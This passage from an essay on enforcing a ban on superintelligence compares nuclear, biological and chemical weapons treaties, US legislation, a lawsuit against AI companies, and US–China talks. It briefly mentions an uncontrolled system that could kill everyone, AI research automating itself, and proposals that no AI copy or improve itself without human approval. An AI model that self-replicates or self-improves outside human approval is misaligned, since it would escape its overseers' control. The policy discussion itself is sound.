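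### Lessons from weapons treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear sites with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. But India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. Nuclear deterrence has so far survived these failures. A ban on superintelligence would need a much better record if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

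The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban on research can be hard to enforce. It opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, some in laboratories that appeared to be civilian. AI research would be at least as easy to disguise, because a good idea about training can fit on one page. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspections, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities its members declared, but such facilities are easier to inspect than the ideas behind AI research.

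Governments tend to ban what they can check. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Similarly, a first AI treaty would probably cover large data centres but not research. Without limits on research, though, better algorithms could make a cap on computing power ineffective within a few years.

A more hopeful example from biology is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to rule out some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) and restrict others. Regulators relaxed the resulting rules as evidence of safety accumulated. This was close to a conditional ban, and it worked without a treaty. But the experiments were small, most of the scientists worked at universities, and no company had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in continuing.

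### Congress and the courts

The Sanders–Casar Act would impose the broadest ban yet proposed in the US Congress. It would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which partly answers Marcus, but the American ban would not depend on one.

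Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on far milder rules. But views on AI don't always follow party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon already both oppose data centres.

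In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban has a better technical rationale than one on all AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Automated research could speed up the algorithmic progress that makes compute limits less effective, and banning it would leave most uses of AI legal. But Anthropic's models already do part of the company's research, so the law would have to define how much automation is allowed. Enforcement would also require inspectors inside the companies, because self-improvement wouldn't be visible in satellite images.

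Some opponents of the AI companies have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

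Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. But California generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. The non-profits may still be able to meet this requirement, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies they sued, and Chinese competitors could continue.

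### Could the United States and China agree?

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to make because neither government wanted to give AI that decision, and it did not provide for inspections.

Scientists from the two countries have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Hinton, Bengio and leading Chinese researchers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Sanders has since announced a public discussion at the US Capitol between leading researchers from both countries, according to Kashmir Reader. Such meetings can help each side understand the other's concerns, but senators and scientists can't commit a government to inspections.

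Trump has refused to slow AI down, and *Qiushi*, which warned of an intelligence explosion, did not call on China to do so either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US and China could begin by declaring every data centre with more than 100,000 chips. Neither would reveal much, since the other's intelligence agencies can probably find those sites already, and inspectors could practise on them before having to look for smaller ones.
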